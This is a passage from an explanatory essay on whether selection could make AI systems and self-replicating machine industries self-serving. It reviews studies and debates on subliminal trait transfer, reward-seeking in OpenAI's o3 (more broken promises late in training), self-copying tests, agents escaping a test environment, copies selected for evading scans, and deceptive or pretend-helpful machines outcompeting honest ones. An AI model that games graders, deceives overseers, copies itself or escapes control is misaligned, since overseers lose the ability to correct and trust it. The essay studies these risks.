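The trait could also be present without showing in the models' answers, so testing them under only one condition could miss it. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that normally comes before each question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every question.

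A student model may also acquire a trait slightly different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with teachers that favoured red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training the students shifted towards reds in general, but some ended up favouring a neighbouring shade over the teacher's own. Unlike a copied file, which either matches the original or doesn't, a trained trait can turn into a similar one that still looks roughly right.

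Researchers disagree about how widespread subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from a training method called LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study's experiments when training changed every weight. Another group also found the effect reliably only with methods like LoRA, but thinks this explains how it works rather than making it an artefact. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that handle images, though it varied with the model and the kind of data.

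*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then relaxes the restriction. The method greatly reduced the transfer of unwanted traits while keeping much of the improvement at the task. But training on data from a teacher with no special preference could also change a student's preferences. A machine industry that wanted to preserve the aims of its planning software should therefore copy the software file wherever possible, and treat every retraining as a redesign that could change those aims.

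### Selection inside training

The unwanted aims found in present AI models come from training, not from random copying errors. Faulty chips sometimes corrupt calculations during training, but nobody seems to have traced an unwanted aim to this. Reinforcement learning is more important. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles selection among behaviours inside a single model, and it can favour behaviour that scores well even when the developers wanted something else.

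*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or to do what its developers want. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of each model on invented documents in which the two differed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

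They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences generally rose during training. Little changed when the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders. This makes it less likely that the model was just becoming more responsive to documents of any kind.

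Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried their method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Because this was a small project on a different model, it is better evidence that the effect isn't universal than that the o3 result is wrong.

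Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Its aim is similar to that of the Price equation, with behaviours in place of organisms. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

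A simplified example shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round raises the odds of every strategy that works on that round's task by 1%. Each task has a trick that works only on that task. A general strategy, finding out what the grader wants, works on every task but starts out 10,000 times less common than any one trick. If all the rounds use the same task, its trick and the general strategy gain equally, so the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each trick gains in only 10 rounds while the general strategy gains in all 1,000, so the general strategy ends up almost twice as common as any one trick.

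*Physics of RL* presents another simple model in which more varied training can also make up for reward-seeking being rare at first. If this is right, the varied training that an infrastructure's planning software would need to cope with mines, farms and hospitals could also favour software that aims for a high score. Once such an aim was in the weights, error correction would preserve it in every copy.

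### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In all the experiments with AI models described above, people did the copying or set up the software that did it. To start its own lineage, a model would have to copy itself without help. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models had set up working copies of themselves on the same computer. One succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9 of 10. The test was fairly easy, because the models had access to their own files and nobody tried to stop them.

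The UK AI Security Institute tests skills a model would need to spread on the internet, such as renting computers, earning money to pay for them and keeping its copies running. It reported that the best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. In its 2025 tests, models could rent computers and get their weights past simple security, but they often failed identity checks and had trouble keeping copies running for long. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what the best ones can do now. However, the tests covered separate tasks in controlled conditions, and a model that succeeds at most of them might still fail to complete them all in a row while people try to stop it.

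A model that did complete them would still depend on computers that people build, power and repair. In terms of closure, it would be closer to the robot that inserts a fuse than to a self-copying industry. Its copies would also normally be exact, so random errors would produce very little variation for selection to act on. The lineage could still change quickly if the copies rewrote their own software or trained their successors.

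## Would selection favour self-serving machines?

Selection would probably favour self-serving machines if machines controlled their own copying and competed for the means to do it. Nearly everyone who writes about this accepts that, but they disagree about whether AI is moving towards those conditions and whether people could prevent it.

In this debate, a selfish trait is one that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines it. A program can have such a trait without wanting anything. For example, an AI system might help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. People would then have less control over how those successors work.

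### Competition between AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues from three premises that competition will make AI selfish.

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many of them, they differ, and some leave more copies than others.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or return the favour.
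3. Neither exception will protect people once AI systems are far more capable than they are.

If all three are true, the AI systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish. For example, cities might buy software to run their waterworks. One program explains each decision and waits for an engineer's approval, while a rival acts at once and saves money. If the ratio of cities using the rival to cities using the cautious program rises by 20% a year, the rival will go from 1% of cities to half in about 25 years, even though no city intended to give up control.

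In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and build up slowly. AI engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from one another, so it is often unclear which system descends from which. But this doesn't settle whether the results will be selfish. The faster program in the waterworks example would have spread even if engineers had designed every feature of it.

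The claim that neither exception will protect people is also open to doubt. As long as people decide which systems get chips and electricity, a system that helps people gets something in return, much as Butler expected of machines that depended on people.

### Breeding docile machines

Boudry and Friederich have a better objection to the idea that selection usually favours selfishness. They argue that what selection favours depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry explains in Human Progress that people usually kill dogs that attack humans, or at least don't let them breed. He and Friederich think AI is in much the same position, because people decide which systems to copy. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so selection should make AI more docile.

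In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged this comparison in a PNAS paper on "evolvable AI". The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to select for and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control.

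Their main worry about breeding is that people will breed AI for intelligence. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to fence in, but breeding AI systems to plan better may make them harder to contain. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the argument that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

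Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and that the machines now beat every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. Software that runs an industry has to predict what people will do and find ways around shortages, and the same abilities could help it get around people. OpenAI's o3 model is a more relevant and less reassuring case, since its behaviour came to depend more on what its grader supposedly wanted as training went on.

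People may also have less control over copying than dog breeders do. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and share the result, which Müller and colleagues think is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are unlikely to produce a single selfish type. This argument holds for traits on which tastes differ, but some traits are an advantage under any breeder. Dogs vary widely in shape, but nearly all are good at getting people to feed them. Similarly, nearly every buyer of infrastructure software would test it first, so software that did well in tests would spread whatever else buyers wanted.

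Developers may want docile AI, but Müller and colleagues point out that online platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry agrees that such selection could do harm, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could, but he blames the companies' aims rather than blind evolution. He also notes that the pressure to please has already led AI systems to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

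Selecting machines for how well they please people would be a poor way to run infrastructure. If towns chose water plant designs by customer ratings, designs that improved the taste would spread instead of designs that used the money to remove lead, which nobody can taste.

Boudry published a short version of these arguments as a letter to PNAS in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. If a program makes one dangerous decision in a million, a test of 100,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that this is a risk, but says that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Dog breeding is a poor comparison when the same software runs everywhere, because a bad dog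 bites only a few people, while a fault in every water plant's controls could leave a whole country without water.

### Does a program have a self to serve?

Boudry also doubts that today's AI systems can be self-serving. A moth whose wings evolved to look like something else gains by deceiving birds, because it survives to leave more offspring. Boudry thinks a language model gains nothing from a false answer, because its future copying doesn't depend on fooling anyone. He attributes most apparent deception by models to their imitation of human writing.

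Reinforcement learning can favour answers that fool the grader. Boudry says companies train against deception, which should make it a disadvantage, but they can do this only when they notice it. Selection can favour whatever an inspector misses, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to stop copying themselves during tests.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a broader reason for thinking that language models have no aims of their own. Organisms die unless they find food and repair themselves, so natural selection has left them with drives that help them survive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because doing so protected its ancestors from poison. Language models, by contrast, produce text for people and take their goals from users' instructions. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves, compete for resources or dominate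 anyone.

Heylighen's argument is much less reassuring about a self-replicating infrastructure. Machines that find their own energy, repair themselves and build their replacements are doing what Heylighen thinks gave organisms their values. An important difference is that engineers could design the machines' repair routines, whereas organisms acquired theirs through selection. A robot that keeps a water plant running for a town's benefit would need some further change before it put the plant's survival ahead of the town's water.

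Boudry also writes that AI systems will do nothing unless asked. Readers of *What Does AI Want?* objected that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Nobody had bred them to escape, and multiplying doesn't seem to have been their aim. The incident therefore does little to show that AI is evolving like a wild species, but it is good evidence that software can act against people's wishes without evolving that way.

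### If copying escapes human control

Müller and colleagues are more worried about the ecosystem scenario. They argue that AI systems may soon be able to copy themselves without permission, that attempts to stop them will select for those best at escaping, and that the survivors could gain new abilities much faster than living things do. They conclude that such systems would eventually harm people, even if nobody designed them to.

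Müller and colleagues have some evidence that unauthorised copying is possible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or exploited security flaws to install copies on other computers. They accept that evolution hasn't yet produced this behaviour. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they also acknowledged in their April paper that known agents couldn't yet fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained the systems.

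They see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people still chose the tests that largely determined which agents had descendants. He is right about that experiment, but selection would work differently if copies of such agents had to earn their own computing time.

Copying also has to produce differences that later copies inherit. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce itself with such differences, although the experimental setup supplied the training and computing. It also finds that this evolution may be self-limiting, because a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly.

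A simple example illustrates the claim that imperfect control selects for escape. Suppose there are 10 million unauthorised copies of a program, and 1,000 of them have a change that hides them from security scans. A scan that deletes 99.9% of the visible copies leaves about 10,000 visible copies and all 1,000 hidden ones. After a second scan, about 99% of the remaining copies are hidden.

Boudry agrees that escaped AI would be hard to eliminate, but expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. People have been fighting computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and defenders can develop new scans that find hidden copies. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without mutating. Experience with viruses is therefore limited evidence about programs that could change themselves after every scan.

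He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites usually need living hosts, and a self-sufficient industry would not need people. A more worrying comparison, which Müller and colleagues also use, is with the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen. Those microbes made much of the Earth uninhabitable for older forms of life simply by growing. Boudry mentions another exception, that our ancestors drove large animals to extinction, but he expects people to have well-behaved AI on their side against any that escapes.

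An escaped system might keep some of its good behaviour for a while. One of Boudry's readers noted that feral dogs are still friendlier to people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. But *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species return to the wild, explains that domestication is not always a one-way process. Good behaviour would last only if the escaped copies kept inheriting it and it didn't reduce their number of descendants too much.

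The April paper's most distinctive claim is that AI could acquire useful code without waiting for a chance mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from other kinds of bacteria. A language model could identify what it needed to survive, find suitable code on the internet and install it. Random errors would almost never produce an ability that required several specific changes at once, but a program that could find the code might acquire that ability within hours.

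Boudry and Friederich think that sharing code so freely would weaken natural selection by mixing lineages. But sharing and selection can work together, as in bacteria, where a resistance gene can spread both by moving between cells and by helping its carriers survive. Still, a program that runs a water plant would look for code that helps it supply water, and would look for ways to spread only if spreading already served its goals. The ability to find code could therefore make a self-serving program much more dangerous, but it doesn't explain how the program became self-serving.

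The two sides also disagree about how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues say the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the risk is certain. Boudry replies that excessive caution can also kill people, such as those who died from air pollution because countries avoided nuclear power. Neither argument helps estimate how likely an escape is, and both sides would still ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

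### Would self-sufficient machines inevitably kill people?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think no amount of control would be enough. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes their theory that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem can't remain compatible with biological life, even in principle. The reasoning, much of which Ellen explains in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, goes roughly as follows.

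1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machinery must keep replacing its parts, and both the parts and the code they carry will vary.
2. Variants become more common if their effects on the world help to maintain or copy them.
3. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects.
4. Machines need different conditions from people, so the effects that build up will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

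The machines in this argument could vary even without copying errors, because machines that learn keep producing new code and no two physical parts are exactly alike. Ellen agrees that a computer can easily fix a flipped bit by comparing it with the original. But keeping nine copies of the blueprint would not prevent the variation in code or parts. Checking new code and parts against fixed standards could reduce both.

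A reader asked in the comments on *Deconfusing AI and evolution* how a single superintelligent system could evolve, since selection needs a population. Ellen replied that the system's parts are the population. This is only half convincing, because a bearing doesn't make more bearings. In a centrally planned industry, a design spreads when the planner orders more of it, so selection favours whatever the planner measures. A pump whose meter reads 5% too high would look better than it is, and the planner might replace good pumps with more of that design. Central planning would remove most of the competition between factories, but people would still have to check the meters.

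Control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat can keep a room warm even if someone unexpectedly opens a window. Ellen is right that nobody could predict everything that billions of machines would do to the world, but people could set limits on what they care about, such as air quality, temperature and the amount of farmland, and have the machines cut back when any of these neared its limit.

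This would miss any harm that nobody thought to measure. Around 1930, chlorofluorocarbons seemed ideal gases for refrigerators, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and the layer is now recovering. So people can miss a harmful effect for decades and still correct it, if it is slow enough and they can still change what industry does.

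Ellen also asks what would correct the controller, and what would correct that. One reader suggested using redundancy to keep the controller from ever changing. Majority voting could preserve its software, but an unchanging controller might not recognise a new kind of harm. If it learned to recognise new harms, people would need a way to check what it had learned.

Ellen argues that among quadrillions of variants, some are bound to have an advantage. That is very likely, but inspectors can stop a variant with a small advantage by catching only a small share of its copies. The main danger is a variant that inspectors can't distinguish from the rest.

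**How long it would take.** Ellen quotes a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mutation with a 3% advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The usual approximation is

t = 2 ln(N) / s

where t is the number of generations, N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. If the mutation is in the design of a factory that lasts ten years, 768 generations take nearly 7,700 years. If it is in software that the machines replace every week, they take 15 years.

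Ellen objects that advantages aren't constant. The gene for sickle cell disease protects people where malaria is common but is harmful elsewhere. Ellen also expects learning to speed up evolution, because it changes code much faster than random mutation does. These are good reasons not to forecast with the formula, but they don't provide an alternative. Landry has estimated that selection could cause extinction in under 500 years. One commenter thought a superintelligent system might keep the effect too small to measure until the Sun died. Ellen acknowledges that someone still needs to calculate the rate.

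The final step of the argument, that machines need conditions that would kill people, is the weakest. Chipmakers melt silicon at more than 1,400°C, but they do it in furnaces inside factories where people work. Metal would rust less without oxygen in the air, but painting it is far cheaper than changing the atmosphere. A more plausible danger is competition over things that both machines and people can use, such as land, water and energy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also warns that an efficient replicator would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

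Landry and Ellen make a good case that perfect control is impossible. But they don't show that every form of imperfect control eventually fails, which they would also have to do to show that extinction is inevitable.

### Merging with people

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey and his co-author Hochberg ask, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to a different outcome, in which the two become a single unit that evolves together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares such a union to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cells.

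People and AI would have to reproduce together for this to happen. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* discusses how this might work if the AI on parents' devices were copied to their children's devices. AI that helped families raise more children would then spread along with those families. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers how a tool could eventually become part of a new individual in this way.

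After such a merger, AI would benefit from human survival, but the two would not always benefit from the same things. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from one of those ancient microbes, usually pass only from mothers to offspring. In some plants they prevent pollen production, which doesn't harm the mitochondria because pollen doesn't carry them. If AI could also spread between unrelated people, it could gain by attracting new users even when this harmed the families it already served. Selection would also favour AI that led people to have more children, whether or not it improved anyone's life.

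Humans probably reproduce too slowly for this to protect them from rapidly changing machines. By the same formula, a partnership with a 3% advantage would take about 1,500 generations, or 38,000 years, to spread through eight billion people. Rainey's idea also fits a personal assistant better than a steelworks, which children don't inherit in the sense the idea requires.

### Three facts that matter

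These writers disagree partly because they assume different things about who controls copying. Boudry thinks people control nearly all of it today. Müller and colleagues think open-weight models and self-copying agents are weakening that control, while Landry and Ellen think people would lose it permanently once machines were self-sufficient. Control may also vary within one industry. For example, people might have to approve every new factory while the factories' software copied itself freely.

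They also differ on how much variation later copies inherit. Exact copies of a model's weights carry almost no variation, but an agent can also pass on its instructions, memories and tools. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking for this kind of inheritance, independent copying, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to outside resources. A system with all five could form an evolving lineage even if its underlying model never changed.

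The strength of competition matters too. Hendrycks expects companies to compete so hard that they hand more and more control to AI, while Boudry and Friederich think a competitive market can still reward safe products. In a self-replicating infrastructure, much would depend on how the machines divided scarce materials. If factories had to outbid one another for steel, those that kept more of their output could buy more steel and build more factories. If a planner allocated steel according to how much water each factory supplied to people, a factory that kept more of its output would get less steel.

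## Would machines that no longer need people go on supporting them?

In formal models of this question, machines go on supporting people only while helpful machines leave more copies than unhelpful ones. If people repair helpful and unhelpful machines alike, a machine that needs people still gains nothing by helping them. This undercuts Butler's expectation that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. The outlook is worse when people trade machines than when they choose which ones to copy, and worst when they only repair them. However, some of the most pessimistic results rest on assumptions that designers could make false.

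### People choose which designs to copy

Harris models AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in living things are small, and a later one can reverse an earlier one. But an AI system could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and later generations would be very unlikely to return to the original. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in a tree, where each branch runs from a program to a successor it might design and no path leads back. The programs determine which branches a lineage takes. People decide only how much computing each program gets for its successors, and this amount is the program's fitness.

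Giving the best programs the most computing doesn't guarantee improvement, because people can choose only among the designs the programs produce. If every program can produce only a slightly worse successor, the population gets worse forever. Fisher's 1930 proof that selection raises average fitness assumes that offspring are as fit as their parents.

Early success can also be misleading. Suppose one program triples its numbers in the first generation but its descendants only replace themselves, while another program's lineage grows by 20% in every generation. The second lineage is larger by the seventh generation. Harris calls the average factor by which a lineage multiplies over the very long run its lineage exponent. People can't work out this number from a program's own performance alone.

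Harris finds a condition under which fitness does rise. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which performs just as well as the original and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, then

average fitness → f*

where f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach or approach. Suppose η is 10%, and a program that doubles its numbers each generation designs successors that only replace themselves. After one generation, the locked copies are outnumbered nine to one, but they double each time and are in the majority four generations later. A bad redesign can't destroy what the lineage had already achieved. If fitness has no upper limit, this protection is weaker, and useless programs can keep making up a large share of the population.

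A machine industry could meet the locking condition by always building some of its new factories to the old, error-corrected blueprint. But this would only maximise whatever people reward. Suppose a program's fitness is

f = usefulness + deception

where deception is the extra computing it gets by fooling the people who judge it. Harris proves that, with locking, selection drives both parts to their maximum. If usefulness can earn up to 10 units of computing and deception up to 5, an honest program gets at most 10 and an equally useful deceptive one gets 15. After ten generations, the deceptive lineage has grown 58 times as much as the honest one.

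This result depends on the assumption that programs can deceive without becoming less useful. In the model, the two abilities evolve independently. If inspectors caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing, deception would lower fitness instead. Harris suggests judging programs on tasks with objective results, which would remove the advantage of fooling people. Programs might still find ways to raise their scores without doing the job any better.

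Even a population whose average fitness is close to the maximum could be dangerous if one bad program can poison a city's water, because bad designs would still appear occasionally. Harris also leaves out programs that adjust their behavior to how people are judging them, which OpenAI's o3 model already seemed to do.

### Markets choose

People could instead leave the choice to prices. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software sets h, the number of new machines the machine makes before switching to consumer goods, and every new machine gets a copy of that software. Machines last one period, so the best value of h is 1, which replaces each machine and leaves the rest of its output for people.

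Suppose a machine produces 1.5 units of output per period, made up of one new machine and 0.5 units of goods. A copying error then raises the number of new machines, h, from 1 to 1.1, which leaves 0.4 units of goods. If nothing limits their growth, the altered machine's descendants double in number in a little over seven periods.

Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices can contain "rogue" machines. In their model, people still own the electricity, and firms decide how much each machine gets. They call an equilibrium stable if a few rogue machines that appear always remain a negligible share of the total.

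If everyone can see each machine's software, a stable and efficient equilibrium exists. Rogue machines sell at their own price, which can fall to zero. A firm then earns nothing from the extra machines a rogue machine makes, so it gives the rogue machine enough electricity to make at most one copy of itself.

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at one price and receive the same electricity. Any machine with h above 1 then multiplies, and the efficient equilibrium collapses. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people get no goods. It is stable because every machine already uses its whole output to replace itself, so no mutant can do better.

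One might expect a fairly good view of the machines to be enough. Ely and Szentes let buyers see how many machines each machine made, with a random error of at most a. A rogue machine's numbers then grow in each generation by a factor of at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The first part is the number of copies it makes, and the second is the chance that its reading looks normal. However small a is, some value of h slightly above 1 makes the product greater than 1. As the deviation shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage does. Any imperfection in the measurements therefore leaves the outcome without consumer goods as the only stable one.

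The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, which could be very long. Suppose measurement errors range up to 10% either way and follow a triangular distribution, with large errors rarer than small ones. The fastest-growing rogue then makes about 1% too many machines. If the market scraps the offspring of any machine with an impossible reading, the rogue's share grows by about 0.5% per generation, and it needs about 4,200 generations to go from one machine in a billion to half of them. With measurements ten times as accurate, it needs more than 400,000 generations.

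The model depends most on the assumption that people can neither change the machines' software nor recognise an altered version. Ely and Szentes justify this by noting that people may be unable to predict what a program will do even when they have its code. That is true of present AI systems, but people can tell that a program differs from the approved one without understanding either. A checksum would expose a copying error at once, however slightly it changed h. The model is more worrying for machines that learn or design their successors, because their software is supposed to change.

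The final collapse is also hard to believe. In the equilibrium without goods, machines and electricity are both free, so firms lose nothing by running useless machines. The model assumes that owners of power stations supply the same amount of electricity at any price, but real owners would switch the stations off if they were getting no food in return.

### People only do the repairs

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how selection could favour machines that help people as a kind of insurance, if people no longer choose or trade the machines but still repair them after a breakdown.

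In each generation of machines, a common-cause failure strikes a whole lineage at once with probability p. A machine that helps people diverts to them a share c of the resources it would otherwise use to copy itself. After a failure, people repair each helpful machine with probability s and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward help. At an s of 50%, people are equally likely to repair either kind. The machines can also restore themselves, and k is their ability to do so as a fraction of people's.

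A lineage in which no machine helps grows fastest in normal times. But if people reward help perfectly and the machines can't repair themselves, the first shared failure destroys it. A lineage in which every machine helps will survive, but it pays the cost in every generation. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is a mixture, in which the share of helpful machines is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

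or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses by helping when people repair many unhelpful machines anyway. The third reflects the fact that machines have less need of insurance if they can repair themselves.

If the chance of failure is 2% per generation and helping people reduces a machine's growth by 10%, then f* is 0.02/0.10, or 20%, assuming perfect accuracy and no self-repair. A lineage with this mixture loses only 2% of its growth in normal generations, and people restore a fifth of the lineage after a failure. Over the long run, it grows about 5% faster per generation than a lineage in which every machine helps.

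| Accuracy of people's repairs (s) | Helpful share, no self-repair | Helpful share, self-repair at 10% of people's | Self-repair level at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | no helping at any level |

Selection favours some helping only if people's accuracy is above

s_min = ((1 − p)c(1 + k) + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

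which in this example is 85.5% without self-repair and 92.6% if machines can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can. Looked at the other way, helping disappears once self-repair reaches

k_max = (2s − 1)p / ((1 − p)c) − (1 − s)

At 20% of people's ability, even perfect accuracy can't save it. Machines could therefore stop supporting people long before they were fully independent.

These thresholds assume that the machines in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Machines with identical software might all make the same choice. Lo and Zhao also work out that case and find that selection favors either full helping or none. With the same failure rate and cost, people would need to be at least 99.4% accurate, and helping would disappear once the machines' ability to repair themselves reached 0.6% of people's ability to repair them. A lineage could avoid this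 by giving its machines different jobs, but the result is still a reason not to rely on repairs alone.

Regular payment works much better. If people also give helpful machines extra resources in normal times, worth a share B of a machine's usual output, selection favours full helping whenever

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

At 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% is enough to offset a loss of 10%. Allocating steel to factories according to how much water each one delivers would be such a reward.

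Rewards have to go to the particular lineages that helped. If helpful machines make people healthier and more numerous, people can repair more machines of every kind, and unhelpful lineages gain just as much without helping. The people who check the machines face the same problem, because everyone benefits from their work. In the model, they leave fewer descendants than people who don't check, and eventually nobody checks. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because heritable habits change over many human generations, while a government can hire inspectors and pay them out of taxes within a year.

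### When the machines can repair themselves

Selection can itself erode the machines' dependence on people. In the example with 95% accuracy, helping takes a tenth of a machine's resources and raises its chance of repair by 90 percentage points. If putting that tenth into its own repair equipment would raise the chance more, selection would favor self-repair over helping. The switch would be complete, not gradual, because a lineage does best by putting everything it sets aside for repair into whichever option improves its chances more for the same resources.

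Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed number of repairs, each machine's share shrinks as machines multiply. If machines start with 1% of people's repair ability, self-repair reaches the 13% threshold once there are about 13 times as many machines, and the machines stop helping people.

Some helping may also be too little. Lo and Zhao suppose that the human population would grow at a rate γ without AI, and that AI changes its growth rate to

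γ + Λ × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

where f is the share of helpful machines, b is the benefit of helpful activity, d is the harm done by the rest, and Λ grows with the number of machines per person. If Λ can grow without limit, people eventually decline unless f is above d / (b + d).

Suppose the harm is a fifth of the benefit, so that the helpful share, f, must be above 17%. If the machines can repair themselves 1% as well as people can, perfect accuracy gives an f of 19%, and both populations keep growing. At 95% accuracy, f is 13%. Selection still favours some helping, but the human population shrinks towards zero if the machines can also multiply faster than people even without human repairs.

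Small differences in luck can also decide the outcome. A larger human population can repair more, which makes helping people more valuable to the machines, and that help in turn benefits people. The reverse can also happen, with a smaller population repairing less and receiving less help. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. People secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of the runs.

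In the model, people can't decline to zero if machines can't restore themselves at all. As people become fewer, they can repair fewer machines, so each shared failure destroys more of the machine population. With fewer machines, people suffer less harm and recover. In one simulation, the machines collapsed, then people became numerous again, and then the machines did too. Forgan's predator and prey populations sometimes rose and fell in a similar way.

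This protection is much weaker than it sounds. The equations let a population recover no matter how small it gets, which real populations can't do. More importantly, people in the model can live and multiply without machines. If people relied on machines for water and food, the collapse that is supposed to save them would harm them, unless they had kept a simpler system they could run themselves.

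Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs and other values. Selection produced enough helping to sustain people in only 2.4% of them without regular rewards, and in 36% with rewards worth 20% of a machine's output. These percentages are not probabilities, because the ranges used for the values are guesses, but the comparison is another reason to prefer regular rewards to repairs alone.

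### What happens when control ends

People could also punish unhelpful machines directly by limiting how many copies those machines make, but harsher punishment doesn't always produce more help. Lo and Zhao compare machines that ignore people, help them, pretend to help, or escape control. Helping slows a machine's copying by 10%, pretending by 15%, and escaping by 20%. Inspectors misjudge machines that ignore or help people 10% of the time, and they never catch the pretenders. The figures below show how fast each type multiplies compared with an unpunished machine that ignores people.

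| Copies withheld from machines judged unhelpful | Ignores people | Helps | Pretends | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Machines that really help people spread fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, machines that ignore people spread faster. Above it, helpers lose so much through mistaken punishment that machines that only pretend to help spread faster. If inspectors made mistakes only 1% of the time, helpers would spread fastest even under the harshest penalty.

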